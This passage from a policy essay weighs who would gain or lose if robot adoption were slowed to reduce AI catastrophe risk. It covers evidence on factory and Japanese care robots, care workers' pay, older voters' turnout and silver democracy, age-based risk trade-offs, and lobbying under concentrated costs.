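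A young taxpayer has more of her life ahead of her than older taxpayers, so she has more to gain from anything that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Slowing robots could lower that risk only if enough robot-making countries took part. If it did, a cost of a few hundred yen a month would be a weak reason for her to oppose it. She would have a much stronger reason if her father already needed care and nobody else could provide it.

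## Workers whose jobs and wages restraint would protect

Slowing robots would leave some workers better off. When the robots disappeared, care workers gained in the free-market town but not in the town with a fixed fee. Much the same is true of packers and welders. A limit on robots raises their pay only if their employers then have to compete for workers and can afford to pay more.

Economists have no example of a limit on robots to study, so they look at places where robots arrived. A limit might have protected jobs and wages where robots reduced them, but it would have done harm where robots added jobs.

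### What factory robots did to jobs and pay

The best-known estimates of workers' losses from robots come from the United States. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They predicted the spread of robots much as Altindag and colleagues did in their disability insurance study, and estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. At that rate, a limit that kept out five robots per 1,000 workers would have saved someone earning $40,000 about $800 a year in wages.

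These losses may have been temporary. Chung and Lee (2020), cited by Eggleston and colleagues, used the same approach and found that the effect on local employment became positive in more recent years. Altindag and colleagues, using data up to 2016, found no fall in local employment.

In Germany, robots changed who got factory jobs more than they changed the total number of jobs. *The adjustment of labor markets to robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used administrative records to follow workers and local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. An early version of the study estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs offset the loss. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role, though machine operators tended to earn less. Factory employment fell because firms hired fewer young people.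 A limit on robots might therefore have protected a 50-year-old machinist's pay, but it would have done more for a school-leaver hoping to become a machinist.

In Japan, by contrast, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by about 2.2% between 1978 and 2017, according to *Robots and Employment* (2020) by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito. The paper bases this estimate on changes in the prices of different kinds of robot. When welding robots became cheaper, for example, car makers had more reason to buy robots than electronics firms did, because electronics firms do more assembly. If the estimate is right, a limit on robots would have reduced employment in Japan.

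Studies of individual firms usually find that those with robots produce more and employ more people, but have fewer production workers and pay out a smaller share of their income as wages. Eggleston and colleagues describe a study that followed Spanish manufacturers over 27 years. The firms that were already doing best were the most likely to buy robots, and they went on to add jobs. Some of those jobs may have replaced jobs at rivals that shrank or closed, so results like this cannot show how robots affect total employment.

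All of this evidence is about industrial robots, mostly fixed arms that weld, paint or assemble parts. The 2025 and 2026 research covered here adds more about nursing homes than about factories. It also includes models such as Yango's, in which better AI raises wages slightly unless machines are very close substitutes for people.

### Why the results differ

A robot affects the demand for workers in two opposing ways. It takes over tasks that people were doing, which economists call displacement. It also makes production cheaper, so the firm may sell more and need more people for the tasks that remain, which they call the productivity effect. Put simply,

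workers needed = workers before × share of tasks left to people × growth in output.

If robots take over 30% of the tasks in a warehouse with 100 workers, the warehouse needs only 70 workers to handle the same number of parcels. If lower prices bring in 20% more parcels, it needs 84. Output would have to grow by 43% for all 100 to keep their jobs. A firm that exports to a large world market has a better chance of growing that much than one that serves a single region, which may help explain why Japanese manufacturers added workers. The American and Japanese studies also measure robots differently, which could account for part of the gap between their results.

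When workers are scarce, robots can take on tasks without displacing anyone. Suppose the warehouse needs 100 workers but can find only 70. Robots that do 30% of the tasks would fill the gap. If a limit keeps the robots out, the warehouse either handles fewer parcels or raises pay to attract people from other employers, perhaps from a nearby nursing home.

Aging also causes some of the automation. In *Demographics and automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that middle-aged workers do much of the physical work in production, so when they become scarce, their wages rise and firms have more reason to replace them with machines. They estimate that aging accounts for roughly 35% of the variation in how quickly countries adopted robots.

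In their model, as Eggleston and colleagues summarise it, countries that develop and adopt robots because their own populations are aging should not see wages fall as a result, but countries that adopt the same robots because they have become available on the world market could. A limit on robots would therefore probably save more existing jobs in a country with a young workforce than in aging Japan, where more of the robots would fill vacancies. A limit could still raise Japanese wages, since employers without robots might have to give scarce workers larger pay rises.

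### Care robots and care workers in Japan

Unlike factory work, care has to happen where the residents live, and much of it is hard to automate. The closest thing to a test of how robots affect care workers is Eggleston and colleagues' study of Japanese nursing homes in 2017, which relies on differences in robot subsidies. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the study's May 2026 update.

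| Effect of having robots | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +32% | +14% to +53% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | −8% | −27% to +17% |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | +189% | +108% to +301% |
| Managers who call retention a problem | −26 points | −50 to −2 points |
| Care worker turnover | −9 points | −31 to +13 points |
| Care workers' monthly pay | −3% | −12% to +7% |
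| Nurses' monthly pay | −24% | −33% to −12% |

The staffing figures here are larger than those the economists quote, such as 28% for all care workers, because the economists read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages. They say flexible jobs (part-time and temporary ones) roughly doubled from an average of about 12 per home, but an exact conversion shows they came closer to tripling. Either way, nearly all of the extra jobs offered less security and fewer benefits than regular employment.

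The retention result is weaker than it first appears. About a third of managers said keeping staff was a problem, and robots cut that share by somewhere between 2 and 50 percentage points, but this measures managers' opinions. Actual turnover, the sum of the rates at which people join and leave, also seems to have fallen, though that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues also found in their later survey that employment and retention were higher in homes that adopted robots.

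In the 2021 version of their study, Eggleston and colleagues reported in the abstract that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly pay, and in the text they put the fall at about 22%. They removed this result from the abstract and main text of the 2026 update but did not retract it. The estimate is still in the appendix, where it remains statistically significant, along with a reference to a main-text discussion that is no longer there. Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, which summarises the version published in August 2026, does not mention nurses' pay.

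If nurses' pay did fall, the most likely reason is that they worked fewer night shifts. Most of the robots were bed monitors, which save staff from going round the rooms at night, and a nurse who works fewer nights would take home less. She might prefer that. Without a record of hours, nobody can tell whether her hourly pay changed. The fall itself is also uncertain, because more than a fifth seems a lot for bed monitors to cause, and each home chose which employees' pay to report. The 2021 version also found that robots reduced the share of a home's revenue spent on wages by 7.7 percentage points, but the update gives no result for this.

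### How far to trust the comparison

A direct comparison between homes with and without robots shows hardly any of these differences. Managers called retention a problem in 31% of homes with robots and 33% of homes without, and nurses in the two groups earned almost the same. The large effects appear only when the economists use the subsidies to predict which homes had robots. The economists suggest that the homes with the most trouble hiring are also the most eager to buy robots, which hides the benefit in a direct comparison.

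That is plausible, but the subsidies may not be as independent of hiring as the method requires. Municipalities asked nursing homes what they planned to buy, and prefectures based their plans on the answers. A prefecture with an ambitious plan may have had ambitious nursing homes, which would have hired more people anyway. Eggleston and colleagues checked whether prefectures with subsidies differed from the others in income, unemployment, aging or staff shortages and found no clear pattern, but Japan has only 47 prefectures, so the check could have missed a real difference.

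The estimates also depend on what the economists adjust for. Before they account for how many residents each home has and how much help those residents need, robots appear to reduce the number of care workers slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. These adjustments are sensible, since a bigger home employs more people, but a result that changes sign because of them deserves less confidence. The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center says the method could "confidently isolate" the effects of robots. The study describes its approach more cautiously, as suggesting causal effects that need further investigation.

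Even so, there is little evidence that limiting early care robots would have saved care jobs, and some evidence that it would have worsened staff shortages in care homes.

### Why the shortage has not made care workers well paid

Care workers' pay stayed low in 2017 despite a labor shortage, which usually raises wages. There were about 3.6 nursing home vacancies for every applicant in the prefecture of the average home surveyed. Eggleston and colleagues report average pay of 965 yen an hour, compared with a minimum wage of 902 yen.

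The 965 yen average covers care workers paid by the hour, nearly all of them on flexible contracts. Regular care workers earned about 281,000 yen a month. The minimum wage figure of 902 yen looks too high for 2017. Minimum wages differ by prefecture, and elsewhere in the 2021 version Eggleston and colleagues give an average of about 808 yen for the surveyed homes. Japan's official national average was 848 yen from October 2017 and did not reach 902 until 2020. Hourly care workers therefore probably earned 14 to 19% more than the minimum, rather than 7%, which was still little for a job that involves lifting people and working at night.

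Care pay has risen since then, but apparently more slowly than the minimum wage. The 2017 survey's average for all care workers on monthly pay was about 276,000 yen, and Mynavi News reported a figure of about 314,000 in 2026, an increase of 14%. The national average minimum wage rose by 32% between October 2017 and late 2025, to 1,121 yen an hour. The comparison is rough because the two care figures come from different surveys, which may count bonuses and allowances differently.

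The fixed fee explains much of this, because a nursing home can't raise its prices to cover higher wages, whereas a warehouse can raise its delivery charges. If a home spends 60 yen of every 100 it receives on wages, a 10% pay rise costs it 6 yen. With few empty beds to fill, it has to make up the 6 yen by spending less on food or repairs, or by employing fewer staff. The homes in the study were all non-profits, so they had no dividends to cut.

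Low pay then helps prolong the shortage. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* reports that the public thinks well of care jobs, but that difficult work, night shifts and the expectation of a low salary put people off applying.

Restraint on robots would worsen a shortage of care workers that has lasted for years without making them well paid. It would raise their pay only if the government responded with more money, as Japan's did in 2026. In the town where the whole fee increase went to pay, pay rose 13%. A rise of that size would give someone earning 314,000 yen a month about 41,000 yen more, or about 20,000 if employers passed on only half. Care workers could therefore gain a meaningful amount from restraint, but a finance ministry would decide how much and when.

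### Backs and colleagues

Even a care worker who got no raise could lose protection from back pain if robots were slowed. In a government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs in Japan gave lower back pain as a reason. The government's 2015 robot strategy aimed to reduce the risk of such pain, eventually to zero, by having machines help move residents.

Care workers and their managers generally expect such machines to help. In the economists' January 2020 survey of managers at more than 700 nursing homes, about 86% agreed that wearable robots reduced physical strain such as pain, and about 88% agreed that floor-standing lifting robots did. In a separate government survey, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots eased the psychological burden of the job. Nurses interviewed for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive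 Robots* hoped that a robot able to lift heavy patients would prevent back pain.

Opinions like these are much weaker evidence than a count of injuries. A manager who has bought an expensive lifting robot has reason to think well of it, and the nurses were describing robots they expected, not ones they had used. A government pilot in 40 nursing homes found that lifting robots helped prevent pain among staff, but workers said the floor-standing ones took time to use, so a tired care worker with several people waiting may lift them by hand instead.

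Most of these machines would stay on sale under a limit on general-purpose robots. But care workers would lose help in places where today's equipment is awkward, such as a narrow bathroom, and with the meals, laundry and tidying that fill the time between lifts.

The effect on colleagues may matter just as much. If robots make care work bearable enough for people to stay, removing the robots would lead some workers to quit and leave the rest with more residents each. On a night shift, losing one colleague can mean lifting a heavy man alone. Some of the remaining staff would then leave too. The retention estimate suggests that restraint might drive some care workers out, but it is too uncertain to show how many.

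Care workers have their own reasons to want limits. According to research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues, nursing staff welcome robots that do heavy lifting or indirect work such as fetching things, but worry more about robots that bathe people, feed them or keep them company. A care worker could sensibly want a robot that lifts and object to one that takes over the conversations that make the job worthwhile. A cap on the total number of robots would apply to both.

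### Factory, warehouse and driving workers

Warehouse workers look like the clearest winners from restraint. Warehouses have to be near their customers, so an owner who cannot buy robots would struggle to move the work abroad. The owner can also raise prices to pay for higher wages. Warehousing and delivery account for about a sixth of Japan's robot target for 2040, a rough indication of how much work a limit could leave to people.

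Factory workers are in a weaker position, because their products compete with imports. If one country limits robots and its neighbours do not, a manufacturer may lose orders to foreign factories or move production abroad, and a machinist could lose her job to a robot in another country. A limit that covered all the main manufacturing countries would protect her better. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that robots helped Japanese manufacturers grow in the past. If so, these manufacturers also have the most to lose from a limit.

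A limit on general-purpose robots would not stop self-driving trucks from replacing drivers, because those trucks are built for a single task. The limit would protect the work at either end of the journey, such as unloading a van or carrying a washing machine up the stairs. Some drivers might keep jobs doing this work, perhaps at lower pay, since they would no longer need a licence to drive a heavy vehicle.

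The form of the limit matters to all of these workers. A cap or a high tax on robots leaves the task with the people who already do it. A rule requiring a human to supervise each robot creates a different job, which a packer with a bad back might be able to do sitting down. But if the rule lets operators work remotely, employers may hire them in a country with lower wages.

Some of the gains from restraint could go to care workers who leave for better-paid jobs packing boxes, but the people they used to wash and dress would then have fewer helpers.

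### Migrant care workers

Migrants have a different interest in restraint, since fewer robots would give employers and governments more reason to recruit abroad. A person who moves from a poorer country to work in a Japanese nursing home may gain far more than a local care worker gains from a raise. Japan already recruits through agreements with Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, as well as through its skilled-worker visa. South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elder care jobs by 2028, according to a Korea Herald article cited by Eggleston and colleagues.

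The survey shows little sign that nursing homes have so far bought robots instead of hiring migrants. In 2017, 21% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without, and 41% planned to hire some, compared with 30%. Both differences disappeared when the economists used the subsidies to estimate the robots' effect. The most likely explanation is that homes short of staff turn to both robots and foreign workers. But the estimate is so imprecise that robots could have lowered the share of homes employing foreign workers by as much as 30 percentage points or raised it by as much as 22. The survey was also done before the skilled-worker visa existed, when far fewer routes were open to foreign workers.

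Local care workers may not welcome the use of migrants to fill the gap. In a free market, more migrants hold down the pay rise that restraint would otherwise bring. Where care fees are fixed, as in Japan, workers have no such rise to lose, and extra staff make every shift easier. Japanese care workers therefore have less reason to oppose immigration than those whose pay depends on the market. Migrants already in Japan are in much the same position as their local colleagues.

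### If robots could do most of the job

A general-purpose robot that worked well could overturn most of these findings. Hiring seems to have risen alongside the robots of 2017 partly because they left most of the job to a person. A machine that could wash, dress, lift and feed people would compete with workers for whole shifts. Factories would change in a similar way. The German machinists who moved to new tasks after robots arrived could do so because the robots could not do those tasks.

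Japan is so short of care workers that it could use many care robots before anyone lost a job. If the number of care workers stayed at its 2022 level, robots could do 21% of the work expected in 2040 without displacing any of them. Restraint would therefore protect few care jobs until robots did more than that share of the work, though before then it might raise pay if the government increased the care fee.

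Robots could hold down care workers' pay before they threaten their jobs. If robots replaced packers and machinists, some of those workers would apply for vacancies in nursing homes. More applicants would mean shorter waits for frail people and less pressure on the government to raise care workers' pay. Restraint would keep packers and machinists in their current jobs, which would strengthen care workers' case for a raise but leave them with fewer colleagues to share the lifting.

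## Older voters and silver democracy

Silver democracy is the claim, first made about Japan, that older voters' numbers and turnout shift policy toward their interests. Packers and machinists could vote to keep a limit on robots, and older people who were counting on robots for help could vote to end it. If the claim holds, those older people might be expected to win in a country as old as Japan.

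Silver democracy is the claim that governments adopt policies that serve older people because older people are numerous, vote more than younger people, and want those policies. This influence could end restraints on robots only if older voters also noticed that they were missing a benefit they had never received, and blamed the government for it.

### Voting weight by age

An age group's weight in an election depends on how many people it contains and how many of them vote:

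share of votes = share of electors × group's turnout ÷ overall turnout.

Japan last held a national election on 8 February 2026, for the lower house of parliament. Machida City's *2026年2月8日執行 衆議院議員選挙 年代別投票者数・投票率表* gives the number of voters and the turnout rate for every age group in the city, which is on the edge of Tokyo and has about 361,000 electors.

| Age | Share of electors | Turnout | Share of votes |
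|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 14.1% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| 30–39 | 11.1% | 50.7% | 9.7% |
| 40–49 | 15.0% | 57.0% | 14.8% |
| 50–59 | 19.7% | 62.4% | 21.2% |
| 60–69 | 13.8% | 69.2% | 16.5% |
| 70–79 | 13.8% | 70.6% | 16.8% |
| 80 and over | 12.6% | 49.8% | 10.8% |

People aged 50 or over cast about 65% of the votes. People in their seventies were 1.75 times as likely to vote as people in their twenties. But people over 80 were slightly less likely to vote than people in their thirties, so the over-70s as a whole cast 27.7% of the votes, only a little more than their 26.4% share of the electors.

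One city may not be typical, but national figures for earlier elections look similar. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted voters by age in 188 polling districts at the October 2024 lower-house election (*第５０回衆議院議員総選挙年齢別投票者数調*, 2025). People aged 70 or over were 27.6% of the electors and cast 30.4% of the votes.

That small advantage had almost vanished by the upper-house election of July 2025. Turnout rose from 38% to 52% among people aged 25 to 29 and fell from 49% to 46% among people over 80, according to the ministry's later figures. If the age mix of the electorate stayed the same, people over 70 cast about 27% of the votes, roughly their share of the electorate.

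Japan's turnout gap exists mostly because fewer young people vote than in the past. In 1967, 67% of people in their twenties voted, compared with 57% of people over 70. In 2024, the figures were 35% and 60%, according to the ministry. The gap is wider in American midterm elections. Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026) quotes the political scientist David Hopkins, who puts 2022 turnout at 26% for citizens aged 18 to 29 and 64% for those over 60.

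Young people could close the turnout gap with older people by voting more, as they partly did in 2025, but they would still be a small share of the electorate. If each age group kept voting at recent rates, Japanese people aged 50 or over would cast nearly four in five votes by 2060.

Geography adds to older people's political weight. Japan gives rural areas more seats per voter than cities, and rural areas are aging faster. Slowing robots would probably do the most harm in these areas.

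### Frail people vote least

The older people most likely to vote are mostly not the ones who need care. In the October 2024 sample, turnout was 70.5% at ages 70 to 74 and 69% at 75 to 79, but 48.8% at 80 and over. In that oldest group, 42.7% of women voted, compared with 59.6% of men. The Tokyo Metropolitan Election Commission's *令和 8年２月８日執行衆議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要* describes the same pattern in February 2026. Turnout was highest at 65 to 69, and the gap between men and women over 80 was 12 or 13 points, depending on which of the commission's two sets of figures is used.

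Most people in their eighties in 2024 had been in their sixties in 2005, when 83% of that age group voted. Between those two elections, turnout fell by 14 points nationwide but by more than 30 points for this generation.

Age is only a rough guide to frailty, since many people over 80 are well. Suppose half of people over 80 are frail and the other half vote at 69%, the same rate as people in their late seventies. Turnout for the whole age group is 48.8%, so only about 29% of the frail half would be voting. Frail people over 80 would then be about 6% of Japan's eligible voters and cast about 3% of the votes.

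Getting to a polling station can be difficult for older people who need care. Japan lets people at the highest of its five care levels vote by post, and some hospitals and nursing homes hold votes on site. People at lower care levels who live at home generally have to get to a polling station, and may need help from care workers who already lack the time to bathe them.

Snow fell over much of Japan before the February 2026 election. Jiji Press's *Voter Turnout in Sunday's General Election Stands at 56.26 Pct* (2026) reports that the snow had little effect on national turnout, partly because a record number of people voted early. It may have affected the oldest voters more. Yamagata Prefecture's *第51回衆議院議員総選挙 年齢別投票率（過去衆院選との比較）【山形県】* shows that turnout among people over 80 fell from 52% in October 2024 to 46%. Turnout fell by about 3 points among people in their seventies and rose by 3 points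 among people aged 25 to 29. These figures come from one polling district in each municipality, so small changes could be due to chance.

In Brazil, voting is compulsory for most adults but optional after 70. Correio do Estado's *Abstenção de eleitores com mais de 70 anos cai 9,7 pontos percentuais* gives a more detailed breakdown of turnout in the first round of the 2026 election.

| Age in Brazil | Turnout |
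|---|---|
| 70–74 | 68.8% |
| 75–79 | 52.2% |
| 80–84 | 37.1% |
| 85–89 | 24.3% |
| 90–94 | 13.5% |

Some people stop voting because the law no longer requires it, but that alone would not explain why turnout keeps falling after 75. Voto 70+, a Brazilian campaign for older people's participation, asked people over 70 why they were unlikely to vote. Some thought their vote made no difference, and some thought the result would no longer affect their lives. Others wanted to vote but faced long queues, lived far from their polling station or needed someone to take them.

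Frail people's relatives can vote with them in mind. A 58-year-old woman caring for her mother, for example, belongs to an age group with high turnout, and people aged 50 to 69 cast 38% of the votes in Machida. But most people of that age are not caregivers. Japan's 6.3 million unpaid caregivers equal only about 6% of its electors, and other issues, such as prices or taxes, may matter more to many of them.

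### Do governments give older voters what they want?

An aging electorate can change who votes, who sits in parliament and what parliament does, but evidence about one of these does not show whether the others have changed.

Japan's lower house has very few young members. Jiji Press's *Japan Lower House Election Winners Aged 54.7 on Average* (2026) reports that six of the 465 winners in the February election were in their twenties. The average age of 54.7 was slightly lower than the 55.6 recorded in 2024. Since 57% of Japanese electors are 50 or over, the average member is close in age to the average voter. Young people are underrepresented, however, partly because candidates must be at least 25 and put down a deposit of 3 million yen.

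Politicians' age may affect how they spend public money. Charles McClean's 2021 study of Japanese local politics found that younger mayors put more into child welfare, a long-term investment, while older mayors favoured short-term benefits for older people. Towns that elect young mayors may differ in other ways, so age may not explain the whole difference in spending.

The usual argument about national policy starts from the median voter theorem. If voters differ only in how much they want the government to spend on older people, a party must win over the voter in the middle to get a majority. As the electorate ages, that voter gets older, and the winning party promises more spending on older people.

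In *Public Policy and Politics in Times of Population Decline*, the economist Kazumasa Oguro describes testing this idea with Manabu Shimasawa, using data from 2000 to 2010. They found that welfare spending on older people rose with the median age, even after accounting for income, the state of the economy and political factors. Oguro still urges caution about whether silver democracy exists. He adds that older people may have unintentionally put an excessive burden on younger and future generations.

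His caution is justified, because total spending on older people would rise with their number even if no politician wanted their votes. Spending per older person is a better test, because it should rise with the number of older voters if they control policy. Markus Tepe and Pieter Vanhuysse studied pensions in 18 rich democracies between 1980 and 2002 and found little sign that aging had made them more generous for each recipient.

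Comparisons between countries also cast doubt on the theory. Japan's government spends about six times as much on older people as on families with children, well above the average of 3.6 times in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the United States, which has a much younger population than Japan, spends about eleven times as much. Institutions and the history of welfare programmes must explain much of the difference.

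In *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023), the political economist Tim Vlandas argues that retired people depend less on jobs and economic growth, so governments in aging countries have less to fear from a stagnant economy. If he is right, older voters can affect policy just by not punishing a government for failures that hurt other people. By the same reasoning, healthy retirees might not punish a government for slowing the adoption of robots in factories.

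Critics such as Scott Davidson and Achim Goerres object that older people do not vote as a bloc. Class, sex and lifelong party loyalty divide them, as they do other voters, and many worry about their children's prospects. A retired company director with savings and a widow on a small pension may want opposite things from the care system. Goerres, who studied older people's political participation in Europe, also stresses how much depends on the way parties frame an issue and the way institutions turn votes into laws.

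Overall, the evidence supports a weak version of silver democracy, in which older people's numbers make large cuts to their pensions and care risky for a government. It does not show that they can get whatever new benefits they want.

### What Japan's recent elections changed

In the upper-house campaign of July 2025, parties competed openly for working-age voters. The Japan Innovation Party promised to cut social insurance premiums, and that October it became the governing party's coalition partner. The present government plans to lower premium rates for working-age people and is considering higher charges for older users of care, which any government in Japan would be unlikely to do if older voters decided everything.

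But the government also raised care fees in 2026, and no large cut in premiums has followed yet. It may be trying to please both generations by leaving later taxpayers to pay. Oguro suggests silver democracy as one possible reason for Japan's growing debt, but a government that sought young people's votes by lowering premiums could borrow just as much.

In a survey by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reported in The Star's *Poll* (2026), 63% of people aged 18 to 39 were pleased with the February 2026 election result, compared with 48% of people aged 60 or over. A governing party with that much support among the young has less reason to give way to older voters on every issue.

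Neither younger nor older voters simply followed their financial interests. In November 2025 the government approved an economic package without the tax cut or cash handouts that had featured in that summer's campaign. In a poll taken afterward, 37% of people under 40 said leaving them out was appropriate, compared with 30% of people over 70, although many in the younger group had wanted the money a few months earlier.

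It is too soon to say whether young people will keep voting in larger numbers. In Shizuoka City, turnout among people in their twenties fell from 45.3% in July 2025 to 38.1% in February 2026, while among people in their seventies it rose from 65.6% to 69.2%. There was a similar reversal in Noda City, near Tokyo, where turnout among people in their twenties fell from 42% to 32.5%. In Tokyo, however, turnout in every age group under 75 was higher in February 2026 than in October 2024.

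Local elections favour older people more strongly. In Noda's 2026 city assembly election, 19.5% of people in their twenties voted, compared with 53.9% of people in their seventies and 40.5% of people over 80. Japanese municipalities run long-term care insurance and set the premiums that older residents pay, so older voters' turnout could matter a great deal in this area. A city assembly could not change a national limit on robots, but it could press for its removal or spend more on care to make up for it.

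### Do older voters want robots?

Silver democracy works more easily for benefits that older people already know they want, such as pensions, than for care robots. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of people in the European Union said they would ban robots from the care of children, older people and disabled people. Older respondents generally viewed robots less favourably than younger respondents did.

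That result is now mainly of historical interest. Few respondents could have seen a care robot, and the question grouped babies with 90-year-olds. Many people who wouldn't leave a baby with a machine might accept one that helped them to the toilet. The more recent Kyung Hee University survey found interest in that kind of help among older South Koreans.

Opinion may change quickly once people can try a robot that works. A 75-year-old who dislikes the idea today might feel differently after a neighbour's robot gets him off the floor at night. A limit on robots would prevent many older voters from having the experience that would change their minds, which makes it harder to rely on them to overturn the limit.

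Older people might also support slower AI for reasons unrelated to care. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible. People aged 60 or over are about three-tenths of American adults. Even if the 9% were all in that age group, they would be only about 30% of it, so most older Americans cannot have preferred speed.

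Gallup's question did not mention robots or what people might lose in a slowdown. Someone who likes safety rules in general may reconsider when a rule keeps a lifting robot out of her mother's nursing home. Support for restraint would be most secure among older people who had already considered and accepted such losses, but the question cannot identify them.

### Noticing a robot that never came

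A pensioner can see a pension cut on her bank statement, but she has no similar record of the help she would have had from a robot. If a care worker doesn't come, she is likely to blame the agency, or the government for not paying care workers enough, rather than the policy that slowed robots.

Japan's earlier robot plans fell short of the ministries' hopes without any law slowing them. If the country missed its target of 10 million robots by 2040 with a limit in place, voters also could not easily tell how much of the shortfall came from the limit and how much from robots that never worked well enough to sell.

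Some limits on robots would be easier to notice than others. A tax might appear on the bill for a robot. A recall would be more obvious, since residents and staff would see a machine they relied on taken away. If a maker never applied for a licence, people in nursing homes would notice no change. A government that wanted to limit robots without angering older voters would therefore do better to act before the machines reached care homes, which is also when the limit would do the most to prolong AI's dependence on people.

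People could see what they were missing by looking at other countries. If South Korea allowed humanoid care robots and Japan did not, Japanese families could see the robots helping people in Seoul and ask why their own parents had to wait. The comparison would be much weaker if the main robot-making countries had all agreed to the same limit.

Even older voters who noticed the limit on robots and blamed it might not demand its repeal. They could ask instead for more care workers, higher care fees or an exemption for care robots, and any of these might satisfy them. An exemption would weaken the limit only to the extent that care robots could be used for other work. Older voters could therefore get much of what they wanted while the limit stayed in force for mines and factories.

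### Years left to live

Age also changes how much a person gains from safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would soon kill everyone by one percentage point. Someone with 5 years left to live would gain 1% of 5 years, or 0.05 expected life-years, while someone with 55 years left would gain 0.55.

If going without a robot's help for a year is as bad for a frail person as losing 0.05 of a year of life, or about 18 days, then a three-year delay is as bad as losing 0.15 of a year. She gains 0.05 of a year from the limit's added safety, so overall she is worse off by 0.10. The limit would have to cut the risk by three percentage points for her to break even.

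Most older voters do not need care yet, so they are not in her position. A fairer comparison would also account for the chance that a person needs care during the delay and how far off the catastrophe would have been.

gain = cut in risk × (years left − years until the catastrophe)

loss = chance of needing care × years of delay × loss per year

| Person | Loss from a three-year delay | Gain if the catastrophe would come now | Gain if it would come in ten years |
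|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, 5 years left, needs care now | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Healthy at 70, 15 years left, 10% chance of needing care | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Aged 30, 55 years left, no need for care | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The healthy 70-year-old benefits from a short delay even if the catastrophe is ten years away. She is also far more likely to vote than the frail person, so on these numbers the older people with the most political weight have reason to support a short delay. If the catastrophe would come now, the delay would need to cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point to make up for her expected loss of care.

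A permanent limit changes her answer. If she expects to need care for the last three of her 15 years, she will lose the full 0.15 eventually, which equals her gain in the best case and exceeds it if the catastrophe is further off. And if her country acts alone and the limit barely reduces the risk, she gains almost nothing under any of these assumptions. (The table also leaves out what the 30-year-old might pay in taxes or in time spent caring for her parents.)

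The calculation assumes that people care only about themselves. Suppose the frail woman has a 10-year-old grandson with 75 years left. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gives him 0.75 expected life-years, which would make up for her loss of 0.10 if she valued a year of his life at about 13% of a year of her own. With three such grandchildren, less than 5% for each would be enough. If the catastrophe is ten years away, she loses 0.15 life-years and he gains 0.65, so with one grandchild the figure rises to about 23%.

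Many grandparents care a great deal about their grandchildren, which may give them a reason to support slowing robots. But concern for family can also be a reason to oppose it, for example if an older woman's daughter has to leave work early every day to wash her. And some of the people with the most to lose from missing care, those who live alone with no relatives nearby, may have no grandchildren to consider.

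The philosopher Nick Bostrom poses a more serious challenge. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today would want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to arrive. He likens building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People are already dying of aging and disease, which superintelligence might cure, and those who die during a delay would miss the cure. In many of his models, even a high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best delay even shorter.

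If superintelligence would arrive in four years and had a 10% chance of giving the frail woman in the example 50 more years of life, that chance would be worth 5 expected years to her. With a three-year delay, she would die before it arrived and lose a hundred times what she gains from a one-point cut in risk. The 30-year-old would still be alive when it came and would lose little. On Bostrom's assumptions, the conflict between old and young could therefore be much sharper than any that care robots would cause.

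His argument assumes that superintelligence could extend the lives of people who are already frail, and that the treatment would reach them in time. It is also about delaying superintelligence, which a limit on robots would not necessarily do. For many settings of his models, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AI is capable enough, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. A temporary limit on robots could be part of that pause. But if the new treatments needed laboratories or factories that only robots could build fast enough, the limit would make frail people wait longer for treatment as well as miss baths and meals.

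## Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, within and between countries

Votes are only one source of political power. Robot makers can hire lobbyists or threaten to build factories abroad, and unions can stop production lines. A limit on robots could therefore fail even if most voters wanted it. Failure seems most likely when a policy has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, meaning that a few people or firms each lose a lot while many people each gain so little that they have little reason to campaign for it.

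### Why five firms can beat eight billion people

The classic explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Many scholars had taken it for granted that people with a common interest would act together to further it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interested people in a large group usually would not, even if they all agreed on the goal:

1. If a group wins a law, everyone in the group benefits, including people who did nothing to help.
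2. In a large group, one person's money or time makes no noticeable difference to whether the group wins.
3. A self-interested person therefore contributes nothing, whatever she expects the others to do.
4. In a very small group, one member may gain so much that she will act even if nobody else does.

Suppose a limit on robots costs five firms $2 billion each, or $10 billion in total, and gives 8 billion people a benefit worth $12.50 each, or $100 billion in total. A lobbying campaign against the limit costs $100 million.

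Any one of the firms would pay for that whole campaign itself. Success would leave the firm $1.9 billion ahead, so even a one-in-ten chance would justify the expense. A campaign of the same size to defend the limit would take only 1.25 cents from each person. But no citizen would spend $100 million to protect a $12.50 benefit, and one person's 1.25 cents would make no difference. The government therefore hears only from the firms and drops a limit whose benefits are ten times its costs.

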